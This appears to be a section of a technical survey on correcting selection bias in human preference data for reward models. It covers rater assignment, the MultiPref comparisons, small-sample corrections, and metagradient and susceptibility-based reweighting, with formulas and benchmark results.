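Liu and colleagues measured how often people agree with judges of this kind. Two older reward models sorted labels into those to keep and those to reverse, and human annotators checked a random sample of each. The annotators agreed with 69–72% of the decisions to keep a label but only 57–61% of the decisions to reverse one. Combining the two models did not help. At that rate, if a judge marked 250 of 1,000 labels for reversal, people would favor the original label in about 100 cases. Liu and colleagues got better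 results with a pair of models trained in their own curation process, one of which was trained only on human-verified labels. Annotators agreed with 86% of that pair's decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one.

Filtering by a judge can also change the mix of prompts. Djuhera and colleagues first kept only comparisons with well-written prompts and labels that the judge supported. The share of information-seeking prompts was 20 percentage points lower than in the best of the original datasets, and the share of reasoning prompts was 13 points lower. One language model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 80.4% to 79.4%. After they relaxed the filters and added about 20,000 comparisons chosen by task, the score rose to 81.1%.

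### Random assignment

The most informative controlled sample uses prompts and raters drawn from the target population and pairs them at random. This design ensures that two of the three assumptions behind the corrections hold, namely overlap and no unrecorded confounders.

The same idea can measure the effect of having raters judge answers to their own prompts, as they do in PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Suppose prompt writers prefer the longer answer 70% of the time, and randomly assigned raters prefer it 55% of the time on the same pairs. The texts are identical, so the 15-point gap comes from who is judging. Prompt writers may have different tastes, or people may judge differently when they need the answer. To separate these explanations, the developer can also have the prompt writers judge answers to other people's prompts. If they then choose the longer answer 55% of the time, like the other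 raters, needing the answer is the likelier explanation.

Random assignment does not correct for bias in who agreed to be a rater. It also results in people judging subjects they know nothing about, and someone assigned a question about a rare disease may pick the more fluent answer.

Better tools can help with that, but they change what the sample measures. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a reward model's average score rose by 0.4 points with data that annotators had judged from the texts alone, and by 3.2 points with data judged under a full protocol with written guidance, search engines and help from language models. Annotators with a search engine catch more errors than ordinary users, who may never check an answer, so a developer has to decide which group's judgements the reward should represent.

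A company can randomise the responses as well. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should favour the stronger model, while casual users might pick each model equally often. If attentive users pick the stronger model 80% of the time and a group of voters picks it 65% of the time, about half of that group is paying attention. The company can use this method to estimate how many self-selected voters pay attention without running a survey, but it assumes that attentive people agree on which model is better.

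### The same pairs, different raters

When two kinds of rater judge the same pairs, differences in the texts can't explain differences in their verdicts. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair independently, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports 10,461 comparisons and 41,844 annotations in the dataset, and Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) report 227 raters and 5,323 prompts in *ResponseRank*.

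An analyst can test whether experts like long answers more than crowdworkers do by subtracting, for each pair, the share of crowdworkers who chose the longer answer from the share of experts who did, then averaging the differences. With only two raters per group, the difference for a single pair is almost uninformative. Over the whole dataset, the standard error of the average would be at most about half a percentage point if all the verdicts were independent, but they are not, because each rater judged about 184 pairs on average and many pairs share a prompt. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* therefore resamples raters and prompts together when it estimates uncertainty, and an analyst comparing groups should do the same.

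Experts and crowdworkers may also differ in pay, recruitment or age, so a gap between their preferences would not prove that expertise caused it. Nor would it show that the crowdworkers were wrong, because raters can disagree for reasons other than errors in the responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that raters clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs. They read a sample of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the sample, formatting in 20%, an ambiguous request in 20% and errors in the responses in only 14%.

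Shared pairs can also expose false confidence in a reward model, because they have several verdicts each, and a single verdict can't distinguish a tie from a clear win. For pairs on which MultiPref's raters agreed, a widely used reward model with 27 billion parameters gave its favoured response an average 84% chance of winning. For pairs that most raters called a tie, the average was still 76%.

The extra verdicts are also useful in training. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among the four raters to measure preference strength, and trained a reward model to score responses further apart when the raters agreed more. The model did 3 points better on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, than with ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The time raters took to decide, another possible measure of preference strength, did not help.

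### Simulated selection

A developer can also start with a complete set of verdicts, hide some of them according to a known rule, and check whether a correction recovers the result from the full set. Morandi and Viswanathan tested their model of thumbs-up clicks this way. MultiPref would suit a similar test for pooled data. For instance, a developer could hide most of the experts' verdicts on everyday prompts and most of the crowdworkers' verdicts on technical ones, then compare each correction's estimates with those from the full data.

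Such a test measures a method's errors exactly, and the developer can include selection rules that break the method's assumptions. But it covers only the kinds of selection the developer thought of, and real filters may work differently. Failure is therefore a good reason to distrust a method, while success is weaker evidence that it works.

Some datasets can be used to test a correction on a real filter. The published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples on which annotators disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations, including the excluded ones, and found diverging preferences in 24% of the pairs. An analyst could apply a correction to the filtered data and check the result against the full data.

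### Adding a small random sample to a large pool

Human labels are expensive, so a controlled sample will usually be small. In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 per label, so 1,000 labels cost $500. A sample of that size is enough to test a reward model but far too small to train one from scratch.

The sample can instead correct a model trained on the pool. A developer can keep the pool-trained reward fixed and use the random sample to estimate a small adjustment for the error that selection added:

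$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\Big(r_{\text{pool}}(x,y)-r_{\text{pool}}(x,y')+\beta^\top\big[f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

Here $f$ contains a few features that might be related to selection, such as length, formatting or a humorous tone, and $\beta$ contains their adjustments. Suppose the pool-trained model scores a long and a short answer equally, but raters in the random sample choose the long one 40% of the time. The adjustment for the long answer is then $\log(0.4/0.6)$, or −0.41. With 400 such pairs its standard error is 0.10, so training on the pool has clearly inflated the scores of long answers.

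This works to the extent that the selected features capture the error and the error is similar across prompts. Four hundred comparisons are enough to estimate a few adjustments, but not a separate one for every topic. Because the developer knows the sampling probabilities, they can sample rare but important prompts more heavily and then give them proportionally less weight.

When estimating a single preference rate, combining the pool with a random sample helps much more if the pool's bias is small. A random sample of 100 verdicts has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the pool's estimate has almost no noise but a bias of 12 points, the best weighted average puts only 15% of the weight on the pool and has a typical error of 4.6 points. With a bias of 3 points, it puts 74% on the pool and the typical error falls to 2.6 points. In practice, the developer has to estimate the bias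 from the same 100 verdicts, so the gain would be smaller.

### Learning weights from a target set

Some methods skip the question of how the data came to be and look for weights that make the trained model do well on a chosen set of comparisons. Driss and colleagues call this set the target set. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the pool, with every comparison's weight initially set to 1.
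2. Measure the model's loss on the target set.
3. Calculate how that loss would have changed if each training comparison had counted slightly more. This quantity is called a metagradient, because it is a derivative taken through the training process itself.
4. Raise the weights of comparisons that would have lowered the loss, reduce the others, and continue.

If $L'$ is the target loss and $\mathcal{A}(w)$ is the model that results from training with weights $w$, each update is

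$$w\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;w-\eta\,\nabla_w L'(\mathcal{A}(w))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. To save computation, the researchers usually split training into 10 or 20 segments and took the derivative through one segment at a time. Taking it through a single training step was cheaper but worked much less well.

They started with 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena and a small reward model with half a billion parameters. One target set contained 6,796 comparisons about science, mathematics and code, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking the answers. Ordinary training on the Arena votes gave a loss of 0.663 on a separate test set of the same kind of comparisons, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557, which means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct verdict rose from about 52% to 57%.

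The weights also worked well with mixed sources. Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabelled the Arena comparisons and matched 68% of the human votes. Without weights, adding 110,000 of these labels to 45,000 human votes did not improve on the human votes alone, but the weighted mixture did better than either source. In another test, training lowered the weights of votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users.

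A variant calculates each weight from the prompt and responses, using a formula with 4,609 parameters. It can weight comparisons that arrive later. Weights learned with the small model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters. In two of the experiments, the method needed 49 and 58 GPU-hours to outperform alternatives that use less compute.

Overfitting is the main risk. One target set contained 3,000 Arena votes on expert prompts, while the full training set had more than 155,000 weights to adjust. The first few updates lowered the loss on new expert prompts, but later ones fitted quirks of the target set. The researchers used another 100 comparisons to decide when to stop updating the weights.

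The experiments show that weights can steer a reward model towards a target set, but not that the weights removed selection bias from human preferences. The expert prompts came from Arena, so the same self-selected voters judged them, and the science and code target rewards correctness. The experiments also do not establish whether the target set represents the people the developer cares about.

### Reweighting by measured influence

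Wang and colleagues take a related approach to reward models that favour long or heavily formatted answers. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a public dataset of 74,508 comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in several styles. The longer or more formatted answer is correct in the Easy split and incorrect in the Hard split, while both answers have the same style in the Normal split.

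They then sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fitted the data well. If the versions that do better on a training comparison also tend to do better on the Hard split, giving that comparison more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The susceptibility measures this relationship:

$$\chi_{ij}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\;\ell_j-L\big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on benchmark split $i$, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training comparison $j$, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance is across the sampled versions. A negative value means that more weight on comparison $j$ should reduce the loss on split $i$.

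The researchers asked for a higher loss on Easy, a much lower one on Hard and a slightly lower one on Normal. Writing these requested changes as $d\mu$, they set the weights to

$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\chi^{+}d\mu)_j.$$

The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{+}$ gives the smallest change in the weights that should produce the requested effect, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. For 5.3% of the comparisons, the weight came out negative, so the verdict was reversed and the weight's absolute value was used. A second version, with separate goals for each of five kinds of prompt, such as chat and code, reversed 18.1% of the verdicts.

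| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three goals | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen goals | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three goals, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, but the average hardly moved, so the average alone would not reveal the change. The drop on Easy is part of the correction, because some of the original model's success there came from style.

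As a serious side effect, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these comparisons to 0.27, largely because the winning answers were long. Resetting their weights to 1 reversed about two thirds of the drop and kept the improvement on Hard.

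The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the goals and to measure the results, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither is a fully independent test. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. Each new set of goals requires retraining, but the weights can be reused on other models. Weights chosen for three goals raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, but by only 2.8 points in a model from another family.

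### How the assumptions differ

| | Propensity weighting | Learned weights | Susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra data needed | Unrated comparisons, or an unlabelled sample from the target population | Labelled target set | Labelled benchmark |
| Model of how the data were collected | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Can treat opposite verdicts on the same pair differently | No | Yes | Yes |
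| Main assumption | Selection doesn't depend on the verdict, given the recorded facts | The target set represents the intended use | The benchmark measures the bias, and its losses respond roughly as predicted |
| Typical failure | A few huge weights | Overfitting to the target set | Damage to behaviour that the goals leave out |

The difference in the third row gives the learned methods an advantage when verdicts are missing not at random. In the jargon example, propensity weighting can't change the pool's 60% figure if the data do not record expertise. A learned method could weight the verdicts for jargon by 0.6 and the others by 1.6, which produces the true 36%, but it would need enough verdicts in the target set to learn these weights.

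The same freedom makes a poor target set more dangerous. If Arena voters had supplied that set and also favoured jargon, the method would learn weights that preserve the bias. Propensity weights correspond to something outside the training run, so a developer can compare them with logs or sampling rules. Learned weights don't, so a developer can check them only against verdicts that weren't used to choose them.

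A random sample from the target population could supply both the target set and the final test, as long as the two do not overlap. Driss and colleagues also tried different ways of dividing a fixed number of science and code comparisons. For every total they tested, the best result came from using 250 comparisons to learn the weights and adding the rest to the training data.
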